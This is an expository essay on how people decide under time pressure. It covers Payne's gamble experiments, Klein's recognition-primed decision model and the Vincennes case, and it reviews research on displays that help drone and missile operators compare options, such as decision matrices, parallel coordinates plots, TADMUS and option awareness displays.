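Under the limit, the students opened 17 boxes on average instead of 35. The 17 includes repeat openings, so a typical student chose without seeing all 20 numbers. They spent 0.49 seconds on each box instead of 0.67, and the share of their time they spent on the most likely outcome rose from 37% to 40%.

They also moved slightly towards comparing the gambles on one outcome at a time, as someone using elimination by aspects would. On a scale from +1 (studying one gamble at a time) to −1 (one outcome at a time), the average fell from −0.22 to −0.28, a change that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The spread of the probabilities had a much larger effect, with the average falling from −0.12 to −0.37 when one outcome was far more likely than the others.

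Ten other students did the same task with a limit of 25 seconds. They read faster and perhaps focused a little more on the most likely outcome, but their search pattern didn't change. Payne and colleagues suggested that people under time pressure first speed up, then skip the less important information, and change strategy only if that still isn't enough. This order is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between two small experiments, and the change of strategy is the weakest of the three findings.

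The effect of practice is clearer. In the first half of the session, the 15-second limit cut the students' accuracy score from 0.63 to 0.33. In the second half, after about ten timed choices, they scored 0.63 with the limit and 0.61 without it.

Delay can create time pressure even without a single deadline. For example, a missile burns fuel every second its operator spends thinking. *When time is money* describes two experiments on this kind of pressure. Participants generally adapted to it, but those who aimed for accuracy had lower expected payoffs than those who aimed to save effort, because the time spent trying to find the best option reduced what they could earn.

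### Experts who don't compare

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions at work, expected experienced fire commanders to narrow their options to two and compare those. The first fire chief he interviewed told him, "I don't make decisions," according to *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, a 2025 guide from ShadowBox Training, a company that trains people in this kind of decision making. The chief said he just followed protocol, but admitted that nobody had written it down.

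In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco asked fire commanders about unusual incidents that demanded expertise. They examined 156 decision points and found signs that the commander had compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of them. In more than 80%, the commander had recognised a familiar type of situation and known the usual response. ShadowBox Training gives slightly different figures, 117 of 134 decision points, and adds that the commanders made 78% of their decisions in under a minute.

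Klein called his account the recognition-primed decision model. As Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, sets it out, it works roughly like this:

1. The expert recognises the situation as a familiar kind. This immediately suggests which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what should happen next and how people usually respond.
2. If the situation isn't familiar, or something unexpected happens, the expert looks for more information. They may try to build a story that explains how the events came about.
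3. The expert takes the usual response and imagines carrying it out in this particular situation. In simple cases they skip this and act.
4. If the response works in imagination, they do it. If it has a flaw, they try to fix it. If they can't, they drop it and imagine the next one.

The expert may go through several options in this way, but judges whether each one is good enough without comparing it to the others.

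Klein's main example comes from the Persian Gulf in 1988. Two Iranian F-4 fighters were circling near an American cruiser and the unarmed flagship it was escorting, and one of them locked its fire-control radar onto a ship. The captain would have been justified in shooting. He tried to imagine how a pilot who meant to attack would behave, but it didn't match what he saw. The pilots were flying in plain view and leaving their radars on even when they were pointing away from the ships, all of which harassment explained. He sent radio warnings, broke the radar locks and decided how close he would let the fighters come before he fired, and they eventually left.

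The captain compared two explanations, but once he settled on one, the response was fairly obvious. He also prepared in case he was wrong.

Klein's book illustrates the third step with the example of a ship's officer. When an enemy aircraft threatens to fire, one obvious response is to launch chaff, a cloud of material that distracts incoming missiles. The officer imagined doing this and realised that his ship was between the fighters and the flagship, so the chaff might send a missile into the flagship he was supposed to protect. He dropped the idea without needing to compare it with another option.

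### Where the two accounts meet

Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks the researchers set. Payne's students had to pick one of four gambles shown on a screen, whereas fire commanders aren't given a list of options. The students also couldn't use experience to recognize a good gamble before they looked at the numbers.

One of the ten simulated strategies resembles what Klein's experts do. This strategy, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, takes options one at a time and accepts the first that meets a minimum on every criterion. With no time limit it did badly, scoring about 0.3, and close to zero once the researchers had removed the options that were worse on everything.

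Taking the first acceptable option probably works for fire commanders because of the order in which they think of options. In the simulation, options came up in random order, and the first acceptable one was often mediocre. Experts are likely to think of a good option first. Klein describes a study in which chess players of medium ability thought aloud about positions, and the first moves they mentioned were far better than chance. Considering one option at a time is therefore a good method only for people whose experience gives them a good first option.

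Both bodies of evidence have weaknesses. The fireground figures come from interviews after the event, and a commander may have forgotten an option he briefly considered and rejected. The figures also depend on what counts as a decision. According to ShadowBox Training, the researchers chose moments when a novice could have acted differently, and identifying those moments takes judgment. Interviews are also much better at showing how experts decide than whether they decide well. Klein himself writes that nobody can say whether the cruiser captain was right to hold fire, even though it turned out well.

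The laboratory studies can measure accuracy only because the researchers defined the right answer as the gamble with the highest average payoff. Their participants were students choosing for a few dollars, so the results are weak evidence of how a missile operator compares targets.

In both accounts, people in a hurry don't weigh everything. The accounts differ mainly on whether people still compare the options, which seems to depend on who is choosing and whether someone has already laid them out.

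### When recognition fails

Klein reviewed about 450 decision points from firefighters, airline pilots and intensive-care nurses. The decision makers admitted to 25 errors, and 21 of those resulted from lack of experience. In seven of the 21, they had relied on a misleading comparison with an earlier case. People don't notice or admit all their mistakes, so the true number of errors is probably higher.

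One of the errors happened in a flight simulator, when an engine was losing oil pressure and the flight engineer reduced its power without shutting it down. This cut the flow of fuel, which helps cool the engine, so the temperature rose. The engineer had learned about this link in training but had forgotten it. He took the heat as a further sign that the engine was failing and switched the engine off.

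Supervisors of autonomous systems could easily make the same kind of mistake. If an operator orders a drone to turn and it then loses speed, the cause might be the original fault, the turn, or the drone's own software reacting to either. An operator who has never seen that combination knows no typical case that fits it and may match it with the wrong one.

Such gaps are likely because serious faults are rare. The commanders who dealt with the runaway Reaper may have been very experienced, but not in handling runaway drones. The fire commanders also had trouble with unfamiliar cases. ShadowBox Training reports that most of their decisions that didn't rely on recognition came from a single multi-day incident, in which they lacked experience and called in outside consultants.

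Sometimes an expert notices that the usual response doesn't fit. *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study* (Roth, Devorah Klein and Ernst, 2021) describes a helicopter mission to capture a man in a house. When the helicopter was three minutes away, the commander saw a wall around the house that hadn't been in the pictures. The standard procedure was to land outside the wall, but the soldiers had no ladders, and getting past it would give the man time to react. Roth and colleagues conclude that decisions can come from intuition, deliberation or a mixture of the two, and that experts often rely on recognition.

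When people imagine a course of events, they can explain away one awkward fact after another and lose track of how many of these explanations the story needs. The cruiser captain guarded against this by telling his crew which signs would mean he was wrong, such as a fighter suddenly swerving away, as it would after firing a missile.

### When comparing is worth the time

Klein thinks people should rely on recognition when time is short, conditions keep changing, the goals are vague and the decision maker is experienced. Comparing options suits choices that somebody has to justify to others, that involve conflicting interests or complicated calculations, or that call for the best option rather than a workable one. He wouldn't want a pilot to compare options when an engine fails during take-off, or a government to choose the first acceptable site for nuclear waste.

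An operator choosing which of 30 missiles should take a new target has to compare them, because dozens may be workable and there is no typical missile to recognise. Comparing options may also help an operator choose between redirecting a drone and destroying it, if the fault is new and the options differ on several criteria. An operator who sees a familiar fault with a well-practised response gains little from comparing alternatives.

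People can easily underestimate how long a comparison takes. Payne's students spent about half a second on each number when they were hurrying. At that rate, just reading four options on four criteria, plus the four weights, would take about 10 of the drone operator's 20 seconds. A holding action can give the operator more time, and a good display can speed up the comparison by helping the operator understand how good each option is relative to the others, which is called option awareness.

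Neither method works well when the operator has no time to compare options and no experience of the fault. It helps if people have compared the options beforehand and set a rule, as launch ranges do with destruct lines. A machine's recommendation can also help, although the operator has little time to check it.

### Practice and stress

The students' improvement after about ten timed choices suggests that practice should include the time limit. Without a limit, they would have had no reason to learn which numbers to skip. But the gambles all looked alike, and learning to recognise faults in a complicated machine probably takes far more practice.

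ShadowBox Training argues that people can develop reliable intuition in fields such as medicine and the military because those fields provide enough feedback. Its trainers rarely explain the recognition-primed model to students and instead have them work through realistic scenarios. The company sells this training, so its account isn't independent, but the emphasis on feedback makes sense, because an operator who watches a drone fly normally for a thousand hours learns very little about handling a fault. Simulated faults are the obvious way to provide that experience, as long as they resemble real ones.

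Stress affects decisions in several ways. Klein lists some of them:

- Noise interferes with the inner speech that people use to think things through.
- Fear gives people a second job, because they have to manage their own shaking or shortness of breath.
- Working memory, which holds the facts a person is using at that moment, becomes less efficient.
- People look at fewer cues, and may stick to their first reading of the situation in the face of contrary evidence.

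Some of these changes can be useful. Looking at fewer cues helps if they are the right ones, and sticking to one explanation may be better than wavering between several. Klein reports that in many studies severe stress did not make decisions worse and sometimes made them better. He thinks stress harms recognition less than slow, analytical methods, which depend heavily on working memory.

Stress is hard to separate from everything else that goes wrong in a real emergency. In July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In its report, the Navy named stress as a contributing factor and also criticized the ship's displays. Several behavioural scientists told a congressional subcommittee that biased reasoning was to blame. Klein suspects that the displays mattered more than the crew's reasoning.

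## Displays that set options side by side

A drone operator with 20 seconds to choose could spend half that time reading the numbers. A display that sets the options side by side should give the operator less to read. It has to remove options that can't work, put the same criterion in the same place for every option, and show how long each option will stay available.

When a computer removes an impossible option, leaving its place on the screen blank keeps the other options where they were, so the operator doesn't have to find each of them again. It also keeps a place for the option in case it becomes possible again. Nobody could redirect the 2009 Reaper while its link was down, for example, but its controllers could once the link returned. The blank space also shows the operator that the computer ruled the option out, so they needn't wonder whether anybody thought of it.

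When each criterion has a fixed place, the operator can scan down a column without reading labels. This suits people who compare options on one criterion at a time, as the students in Payne's study tended to do. If each option is on a separate screen, the operator has to remember the values to compare them.

Options also expire at different times, so each one needs its own countdown, with signal delay and execution time already subtracted. In the earlier drone example, a single countdown to the drone's arrival at the town would have shown 30 seconds left at the last moment when the operator could start a redirect and still have time to destroy the drone if the redirect failed.

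### The Tomahawk matrix

A decision matrix is a table that sets options against tasks or criteria so that people can compare them cell by cell. Cummings and Guerlain describe one for the Tactical Tomahawk missile. Each row is a missile that can still change course, and each column is a target. A shaded cell marks the target the missile is flying towards. A time in a cell shows how long the operator has left to send that missile to that target, and an empty cell means the missile can't go there. The column for a newly discovered target is red.

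A small matrix might look like this. (The times are invented, in minutes and seconds.)

| | New target | Bridge | Factory | Depot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile 1 | 6:00 | current target | | 9:00 |
| Missile 2 | | | current target | |
| Missile 3 | 2:20 | | 4:40 | current target |
| Missile 4 (circling) | | | | 5:30 |

Only missiles 1 and 3 can reach the new target. The best plan is to send missile 3 there within 2 minutes 20 seconds, and then send missile 4 to replace it at the depot. The operator has longer to decide on missile 1, six minutes, but the rest of the bridge column is empty, so no other missile can hit the bridge if missile 1 leaves.

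The operator can work this out by looking down three columns. A map would show where the missiles and targets were, but the operator would have to remember or look up which missiles had enough fuel and the correct warhead.

In a strike with 128 missiles, the matrix would be far too long to read at a glance. A good filter would show the missiles that can reach the new target and those that could take over an abandoned target. Showing only the first group would hide missile 4, which in this example is the only one that can take over the depot without giving up another target.

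The operator still has to do some of the comparison, because the times in the matrix don't show how important each target is or how soon a missile would arrive. Cummings and Guerlain tried adding the computer's ranking of the missiles, but left it out of the next prototype because they feared operators would rely on it too much.

Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, tested the matrix on 42 University of Virginia students. The students supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, with or without the matrix in their interface. The researchers concluded that the matrix was "a useful tool", but their results did not confirm earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance.

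This is modest support. The experiment compared the matrix with an interface that had none, so it can't show whether another layout would have worked as well. It also gives little basis for predicting what happens with 128 missiles, since the largest strike had 16 and the effect of adding missiles was unclear even up to that number.

A decision matrix can also set options against criteria, like the table of the lake, the field and the airfield. People may then want to multiply the marks by weights and add them up, which they do badly. *The Effects of Procedural Structure and Computer Support*, a US Army study by Fallesen, reports that most of the teams following a structured procedure made arithmetic errors when they compared courses of action, while teams with computer support didn't. The computer should do the sums, but the totals also rank the options, so they act as a recommendation even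 if nobody intended one.

### Options as lines

Suppose a drone with a failing engine is approaching a town, and the operator can let it continue, redirect it, land it now or destroy it. The table gives invented forecasts for each option on four criteria, and lower forecasts are better on all four. The number in brackets is the forecast converted to a score, from 0 for the worst of the four options to 100 for the best.

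| | Chance of hurting someone | Chance of losing the drone | Chance of failing the mission | Seconds until the danger is over | Time left to choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | 5% (0) | 10% (100) | 15% (100) | 90 (0) | no limit |
| Redirect | 1% (89) | 12% (98) | 60% (47) | 35 (73) | 20 seconds |
| Land now | 2% (67) | 40% (67) | 100% (0) | 40 (67) | 30 seconds |
| Destroy | 0.5% (100) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 15 (100) | 45 seconds |

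Redirecting beats landing on every criterion, so landing is a dominated option, meaning that another option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The operator has no reason to land the drone if they can redirect it. This is easy to miss in a table, because four options make six pairs, and checking every pair on every criterion takes up to 24 comparisons.

A parallel coordinates plot makes it easier to see whether one option is better than another on every criterion. The plot has one vertical axis per criterion, and each option is a line that crosses the axes at the height of its scores. The line for redirecting passes through 89, 98, 47 and 73. The line for landing passes through 67, 67, 0 and 67, so it is lower on every axis and the operator can ignore that option. The lines for continuing and destroying cross twice because each option is better on two criteria,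 so choosing between them involves a trade-off.

This works only if the better end of every axis is at the top. If the designer flipped one axis, putting a 5% chance of hurting someone above a 1% chance, the lines for redirecting and landing would cross and the dominated option would look like a reasonable compromise.

The scale of each axis also affects what the operator notices. Here the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance of hurting someone takes up 22% of the axis's height. If the axis ran from 0 to 100%, the same difference would take up 1% and the two options would look the same. How much the difference matters depends on how bad the harm would be, which the plot doesn't show.

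After 20 seconds the operator can no longer redirect the drone, so landing it stops being a dominated option. Landing and destroying the drone both end the mission, but destroying it has a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of hurting someone and a 60 point higher chance of losing the drone. Ignoring how soon each option ends the danger, the two are equally good if hurting someone would be 40 times as bad as losing the drone (0.6 ÷ 0.015). A display should dim a dominated option rather than delete it, because the operator may need it once the better option is gone.

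By the same numbers, an operator who spends 21 seconds making a careful comparison doubles the expected loss if the harm would be 50 times as bad as losing the drone. Under that assumption, redirecting has an expected loss of 0.62 drones (0.12 + 0.01 × 50), not counting the mission, compared with 1.25 for destroying and 1.4 for landing.

### What the Air Force tested

*Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status* (Behymer, Ruff and colleagues, 2015) describes the Plan Comparison Chart, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory designed. The chart shows three computer-generated plans for unmanned vehicles, each with its own colour and letter. Each criterion has a column, with the most important on the left and wider columns for higher priorities. Dashed yellow and red lines mark thresholds, which partly solves the problem of scale, because the operator can see whether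 a plan is acceptable as well as whether it is better than the others.

The laboratory was still evaluating this chart in 2015. The experiment by Behymer and colleagues addressed the simpler question of how best to show whether a single plan is still on track. They compared a pie chart with a bar chart. In both, colours showed whether each criterion was normal, slightly off or severely off, and the width of the bar or slice showed its priority.

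Twelve employees of Wright-Patterson Air Force Base each answered 192 questions about charts with three, five or seven criteria. Some questions asked about the state of one criterion, others how many criteria had a problem, or which of two was more important. The researchers measured the time from when the chart appeared until the participant clicked to see the possible answers. The chart then disappeared, so participants couldn't find the answer by elimination.

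The participants got 97% of the answers right overall and were significantly faster with the bar chart (p = 0.04). They took longest to compare the priorities of two criteria. For three of the four types of question, they were significantly slower with seven criteria than with three.

Behymer and colleagues point to older research in which people judged lengths better than angles. Participants also commented that the bar chart kept each criterion in a consistent position and that "low" was always at the bottom. Both comments support using a fixed layout. But participants read the charts at their own pace and didn't have to choose a plan, so the experiment doesn't show that bars would lead to better decisions.

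The laboratory turned to lines for comparing plans because a separate bar chart for each plan would take up a lot of screen space. Lines may be slower to read than bars for finding a single value. In a later experiment, Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019) found that showing only one plan was significantly less effective than showing several, which at least supports giving operators plans to compare.

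### Showing how each option could turn out

A single forecast such as "1%" hides a lot of uncertainty. A redirect might work well in calm air and badly in a strong wind, and an average would not describe either case accurately. Researchers at MITRE, an American research organisation, and Indiana University developed displays that show the spread of possible results for each option, to improve people's sense of how the options compare, or "option awareness".

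*Requirements for Data Mining the Decision Space*, by Drury, Klein and colleagues, explains how such a display works, using the example of a dispatcher deciding how many fire trucks to send to an emergency. (This Klein is Gary L. Klein of MITRE, not the psychologist who interviewed fire commanders.)

1. A computer simulates each option many times. In each run it varies the things the dispatcher can't control, such as the size of an explosion or the traffic on the way.
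2. It gives each run a cost, which combines the cost of sending the trucks with damage, casualties and the risk that another emergency will need the same trucks.
3. It draws a box plot for each option. A line shows the middle result, a box shows where the central half of the results fall, and "whiskers" reach out towards the best and worst.

In one scenario, people were trapped on a second-floor awning, and the dispatcher could send up to five trucks. Sending one truck had the lowest median, best-case and worst-case costs. Drury and colleagues call such an option robust, because its results are acceptable across the widest range of plausible conditions.

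The best option is often unclear. Suppose a simulation tests two landing sites for a drone in ten different winds and scores each landing, with higher scores being worse. The field scores 20 in nine runs and 300 in the other, while the lake scores 50 every time. The averages are almost equal, at 48 for the field and 50 for the lake, but the spread shows that the field carries a risk of disaster.

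Whether the operator should avoid the field depends on what the ten runs represent. If all ten winds are equally likely and the costs already reflect how bad each result would be, the field is slightly better, and the spread in its results is no reason to reject it. But if someone included a strong wind only to see its effect, one bad run in ten doesn't mean a 10% chance of a bad result. A robust option is most attractive when nobody knows how likely the bad conditions are.

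The operator can choose better if they know what causes the bad result. If the field is dangerous only in a strong crosswind and the air is calm, it will cost 20 and is clearly the right choice. Drury and colleagues treat knowing the causes as a second level of option awareness, above seeing which option is more robust. At a third level, people use that knowledge to improve an option or invent a new one.

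They used data mining, which searches for patterns in large data sets, to find such causes in their fire simulations. Two trucks or fewer always led to a bad result. For a small fire, more than three trucks from Station B always led to a good one if they arrived in under seven minutes. More than two trucks from Station A led to a moderately good result whatever the traffic. So the better station depended on the traffic, which isn't obvious from a box plot.

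An operator with 20 seconds has no time to explore data like this. Drury and colleagues suggest turning the patterns into a playbook, where a decision maker can look up the current conditions and find what usually works. Like the rules for a rocket launch, a playbook covers only the conditions that someone anticipated.

### Does seeing the outcomes help?

Pfaff, Klein and colleagues reported four studies of option awareness in 2013. *Emergency response could be faster, better, and more confident with 'option awareness'*, a Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summary on Medical Xpress, describes one of them. Participants saw 40 simulated emergencies, such as fires, riots and burglaries, and chose how many police cars or fire trucks to send. One group saw only information about the emergency, while the other also saw how each possible number of vehicles would affect the likely outcomes.

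The group that saw the outcomes sent the correct number of vehicles 67% of the time, against 42% for the other group. Over 40 emergencies, that is about 27 correct decisions instead of 17. People who didn't see the outcomes tended to send too few vehicles. Those who did were much more confident, and they took about the same time even though they had more to read.

An improvement of 25 percentage points without slower decisions is large, but much of it probably depends on how accurate the forecasts are. If the model that predicted the outcomes also determined which answer was correct, participants were shown something close to the correct answers, and they were still wrong a third of the time. A real operator has to rely on a model that may not account for the fault the drone has developed. The extra confidence is useful only if the forecasts are accurate, since a convincing display of wrong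 forecasts could presumably make people confident too.

The evidence that such displays make people faster is mixed. Drury and colleagues write that the displays improved speed as well as accuracy and confidence in their earlier experiments, but speed hardly changed in this study. It seems safer to expect people to make better choices in about the same time.

MITRE has since produced a Multi-criteria Option Comparison Application (2025). The published figures measure how much experts expected it to help, so they can't show whether anyone chose better or faster with it.

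### The Navy's display after the Vincennes

Emergency responders told Drury and colleagues, "Just give us more situation awareness and we will make better decisions." Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Drury and colleagues thought situation awareness wasn't enough, because a person can understand a situation and still not know which option is best. The US Navy had earlier built an experimental display based on a view closer to the responders'.

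The display came from Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme the Navy began after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, also trace the programme to an opposite mistake on another American ship, the Stark. Its commander judged an approaching aircraft harmless and held fire, and members of his crew died in the attack that followed.

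The team on the USS Vincennes had 3 minutes and 40 seconds to decide. Five people looking at separate displays reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, but the ship's recordings later showed it had been climbing. The displays didn't show past altitudes, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to remember an earlier altitude and subtract it from the current one. Hutchins and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that was at 14,000 feet a minute ago and is now at 10,000. The subtraction is easy, but an officer might have to switch between three or four aircraft in a minute and remember the numbers for all of them.

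The lack of a history made the mistake harder to catch, but it doesn't explain why five people all got the direction wrong. The official investigation suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

If the officers believed that an attacker was diving towards them, a table of options wouldn't have corrected that belief. They would have judged every option on that basis, and firing would have looked justified.

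The Navy's researchers also had evidence that officers rarely compare options. An analysis of 14 real incidents found 183 decisions, of which 103 were about what was happening and 80 about what to do. The officers compared several options in only 5% of the decisions about what to do. Hutchins and colleagues therefore thought a display should concentrate on helping officers understand the situation.

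The officers in those incidents had no display that made comparing options easy, so they may have avoided it because it was slow. Their decisions are therefore an uncertain guide to how people would decide with better tools. Still, only 20 of the 80 decisions about what to do were meant to be the final one. In the others, officers were trying to get more information, manage their resources or reach a better position. A display that offered only a choice between firing and not firing would have left out most of what they were doing.

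*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a display that fills two touch screens. One part plots an aircraft's distance and altitude over time, so an officer can see at once whether it is climbing. Shaded areas on the plot show the range of the aircraft's weapons and of the ship's own. A row of buttons along the bottom lists the aircraft and ships that most need attention, in order of priority. Another part lists evidence for and against the computer's assessment of a threat.

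The Response Manager comes closest to showing options. For the selected aircraft, it lists the actions the ship's orders call for, such as sending a warning, with a bar showing when the crew should take each one. A line marks the aircraft's current distance, so the officer can see which actions are due, still to come or already taken. The display shows the timing of each action but relies on the orders to determine which one to take.

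Showing when an action becomes possible is as useful as showing when time runs out. Johnston, Paris and Smith give an example from the Persian Gulf in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. Under the rules, a crew could warn an approaching aircraft only after checking that it had left its own country's airspace, and by then it was often close enough to fire. If a display shows this problem in advance, the crew can at least plan for it.

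### What the display changed

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version on eight teams of experienced naval officers. Each team worked through four simulated peacekeeping scenarios, two with the new display and two with only the usual ones. The scenarios involved a large number of aircraft and ships, many of them ambiguous, and gave the teams little time to deal with them.

With the new display, the teams spotted significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships early and midway through a scenario. The difference had disappeared by the end, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. The teams were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against an imminent threat. Recognising a threat earlier is more useful than recognising it later, because options expire.

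The display did not change how many aircraft the teams warned or tracked with a fire-control radar. Some of the experts who scored the runs pointed out that these actions can provoke an attack, so a commander who understands the situation well may have good reason to hold back. The result is therefore hard to count for or against the display.

The officers also talked less, sending fewer messages to pass on sensor data or clarify details such as an aircraft's speed and altitude. They didn't send fewer messages to clarify where an aircraft was, because the version of the display they tested wasn't linked to the map. This makes the main result more believable, since the officers talked less only about information the display provided.

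This study used experienced officers and a realistic task, so it is better evidence than most of the student experiments. But it had only eight teams, and the researchers couldn't tell which parts of the display had helped. They scored defensive actions with a modified Navy performance index. Johnston and colleagues later wrote that getting raters to agree on that index had been a major challenge, so the improvement in defensive actions is less certain than it looks.

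The officers rated the display's usefulness at about 6 out of 7. They disliked one part, the coloured squares showing how well an aircraft matched a known type of threat, and the designers dropped it from the next version, which also had its own map.

The new version was still hard to use. Schmorrow (1998), in *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress*, set a goal of 90% successful completion for tasks such as finding an aircraft or checking whether it was within weapons range. The display missed this goal and another for ease of use, although all the participants said they enjoyed working with it. Officers' high ratings of a display are therefore weak evidence that they could find what they needed in an emergency.

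## How many options to show

Every option on a display takes time to read, but a short list may leave out the best one. An operator who sees only one option can read it quickly but depends entirely on the person or program that picked it.

The benefit of adding options shrinks as the list grows. Suppose a computer can generate many options, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and shows n of them at random. The best option on the list has an average quality of n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one option, 0.8 for four and 0.89 for eight. Payne's hurried students took half a second per number, and at that speed an option with four criteria takes 2 seconds to read. Going from one option to four adds 6 seconds of reading and raises the average quality of the best option by 0.30, while going from four to eight adds 8 seconds and raises it by only 0.09.

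The best length for the list depends on how quickly the options lose value during a delay. If every second lowers the value of all the options by 0.01, each extra option lowers it by 0.02. The sixth option adds 0.024 and the seventh only 0.018, so the list should stop at six. If the loss per second doubles, the list should stop at four, and if it doubles again, at three. Even under heavy time pressure, the list should have more than one option.

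This calculation assumes that the operator reads every option and always recognises the best one, and that the computer picks the options at random. If the computer ranks the options well, a shorter list is enough.

### The Hick-Hyman relation

The best-known formula for how the number of choices affects speed is the Hick-Hyman relation:

mean reaction time = T₀ + b × log₂ N

N is the number of possible signals, all equally likely and each with its own correct response. T₀ is the time it takes to see the signal and move a hand, and b is the extra time for each doubling of N.

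Hick and Hyman found that response time grew with the logarithm of the number of choices, N. Hick's version used N + 1 because he counted the absence of a signal as another possibility. *Information Theory and Cognition* traces the relation to earlier experiments that Merkel, a German philosopher, ran in 1885. Participants rested ten fingers on ten keys and lifted the finger that matched the numeral they were shown, Arabic for the right hand and Roman for the left.

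Choosing among more options takes very little extra time. *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* cites averages from nine studies of young people of 27 milliseconds for b and 270 milliseconds for T₀. The table compares the extra time with the time needed to read four numbers per option, at half a second per number.

| Number of options | Trained response to a signal | Reading every number |
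| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.27 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 4 | 0.32 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 8 | 0.35 seconds | 16 seconds |

The layout of the controls affects the slope, b. In a pilot test with six young people, b was 31 milliseconds when they pressed the button that a light indicated and 68 milliseconds when they pressed the one opposite.

Practice may also reduce how much each added option slows people down, but sources disagree on how far. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that the number of choices makes no difference in well-trained people. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* limits this to tasks where the link between signal and response is very simple or very well learned. *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* cites two studies that still found a sizeable effect after 5,000 and 15,000 trials.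 It also suggests that part of the effect may arise because, with more signals, people use each response less often and less recently. If so, an operator could be slow to choose an emergency command they almost never use, even on a panel with few buttons.

The relation fits trained responses because the person has nothing to compare. They have learned one correct response to each signal and can ignore the others once the signal appears. An operator choosing between a lake, a field and an airfield has no such signal and has to look at what each option would lead to. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* points out that finding the best of several options means evaluating all of them. Depending on the task, the time may stay constant as options are added or grow logarithmically, linearly or exponentially. (The exponential growth it reports comes from a model of collective decisions, so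 it doesn't predict how long one person takes to read a table.)

### One, four or eight options

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has tested list length on choices where people do need to compare options. In the 2019 experiment by Behymer and colleagues, the computer generated eight options for each task and showed either the one with the most points, the four with the most points, the four that were each best on one criterion, or all eight. Showing a single option worked worst, and none of the longer lists was clearly the best. But participants had no time limit, which may have hidden differences between the displays.

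The laboratory published a follow-up the same year with a limit of 30 seconds per choice and a countdown on the screen. Twelve employees of a US Air Force base, aged 19 to 51, chose one of eight vehicles for each task. The vehicles differed on four criteria:

- the points a vehicle could earn (10 to 60)
- the time it needed (15 to 45 simulated minutes)
- the fuel it used (5 to 22 gallons)
- its chance of being detected by the enemy (5% to 60%), in which case it earned nothing.

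A parallel coordinates plot showed one, four or all eight vehicles. Participants could always call up the values for every vehicle by moving the mouse over a criterion or a vehicle's button. If they ran out of time on a choice, they lost 25 of the 480 simulated minutes in the trial.

Two programs ranked the vehicles. Program A used all four criteria, while program B left out the risk of detection, and the participants knew this. A line of text under every version of the plot named the program's top choice. Each participant did two timed trials of about 15 choices each for every combination of program and list length.

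Participants chose fastest with four options and slowest with one. When shown one option, they went looking for the hidden data, although simply accepting the option would have been quickest. They also rated their workload highest with one option.

Choices took about 3 seconds longer with eight options than with four. The difference would be about 0.03 seconds under the Hick-Hyman relation, and 8 seconds if participants read every number. They probably judged some values from the height of the lines without looking up the numbers, and some of those who preferred eight options said they did this. The researchers doubted that 3 seconds mattered in practice, but it would be 15% of the 20 seconds the operator in the earlier drone example had to compare options.

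The effect on the quality of the choices is less clear. With program B, participants scored lower with one option than with four, a difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their scores with four and eight options didn't differ significantly. With program A, the enemy detected more vehicles when participants saw eight options than when they saw one or four. The researchers had expected more detections with program B. They suggested that knowing about program B's blind spot made participants watch the detection risk more closely, and that eight lines cluttered the plot.

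Participants' choices matched the program's advice about 35% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from picking at random among eight vehicles. This doesn't prove that anyone followed the advice, since participants could have reached the same answers on their own. Many said they didn't trust either program, and several thought program A gave too much weight to fuel.

Participants also disagreed about the ideal length: seven preferred a list of four options, four preferred a list of eight, and one wanted four options from program A and eight from program B. In extra trials without a time limit, they could switch between lengths. They more often chose four options with program A and eight with program B, which makes sense if a longer list helps people check a program that leaves something out. Participants chose to see a single option only once.

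Nine of the twelve liked being able to switch. Operators may also want control over how often new plans appear. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), operators could adjust how often the system prompted them to look at computer-generated plans, and most did.

The follow-up is a small experiment on an artificial task. The participants weren't necessarily vehicle operators, and the tasks had names like "Task 1" and no story. Participants had no other work to do, and the researchers thought a single option might do better if people were busier or had less time. The experiment tested only three list lengths, so it can't show whether three or five options would beat four. Because participants could always view the hidden data, it doesn't show how people choose when they have only one option and nothing else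 to look at.

For a choice that takes 20 or 30 seconds, it seems reasonable to show about four options and keep the rest easy to reach. The evidence against showing just one is stronger than the evidence for exactly four.

### Which options to keep

A computer that generates dozens of options has to leave most of them off the screen. The simplest method is to show the few with the highest scores, but these may be nearly identical.

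The drone that could reach a lake, a field or an airfield shows the problem. The table uses the same weights as before (5, 3 and 2), but now the computer counts different parts of the field as separate options. (The marks are invented.)

| | Safety of people | Chance of getting there | Chance of saving the drone | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field, north end | 8 | 7 | 5 | 71 |
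| Field, middle | 8 | 7 | 4 | 69 |
| Field, east side | 7 | 8 | 5 | 69 |
| Field, south end | 8 | 6 | 5 | 68 |
| Airfield | 4 | 9 | 10 | 67 |
| Lake | 10 | 3 | 1 | 61 |

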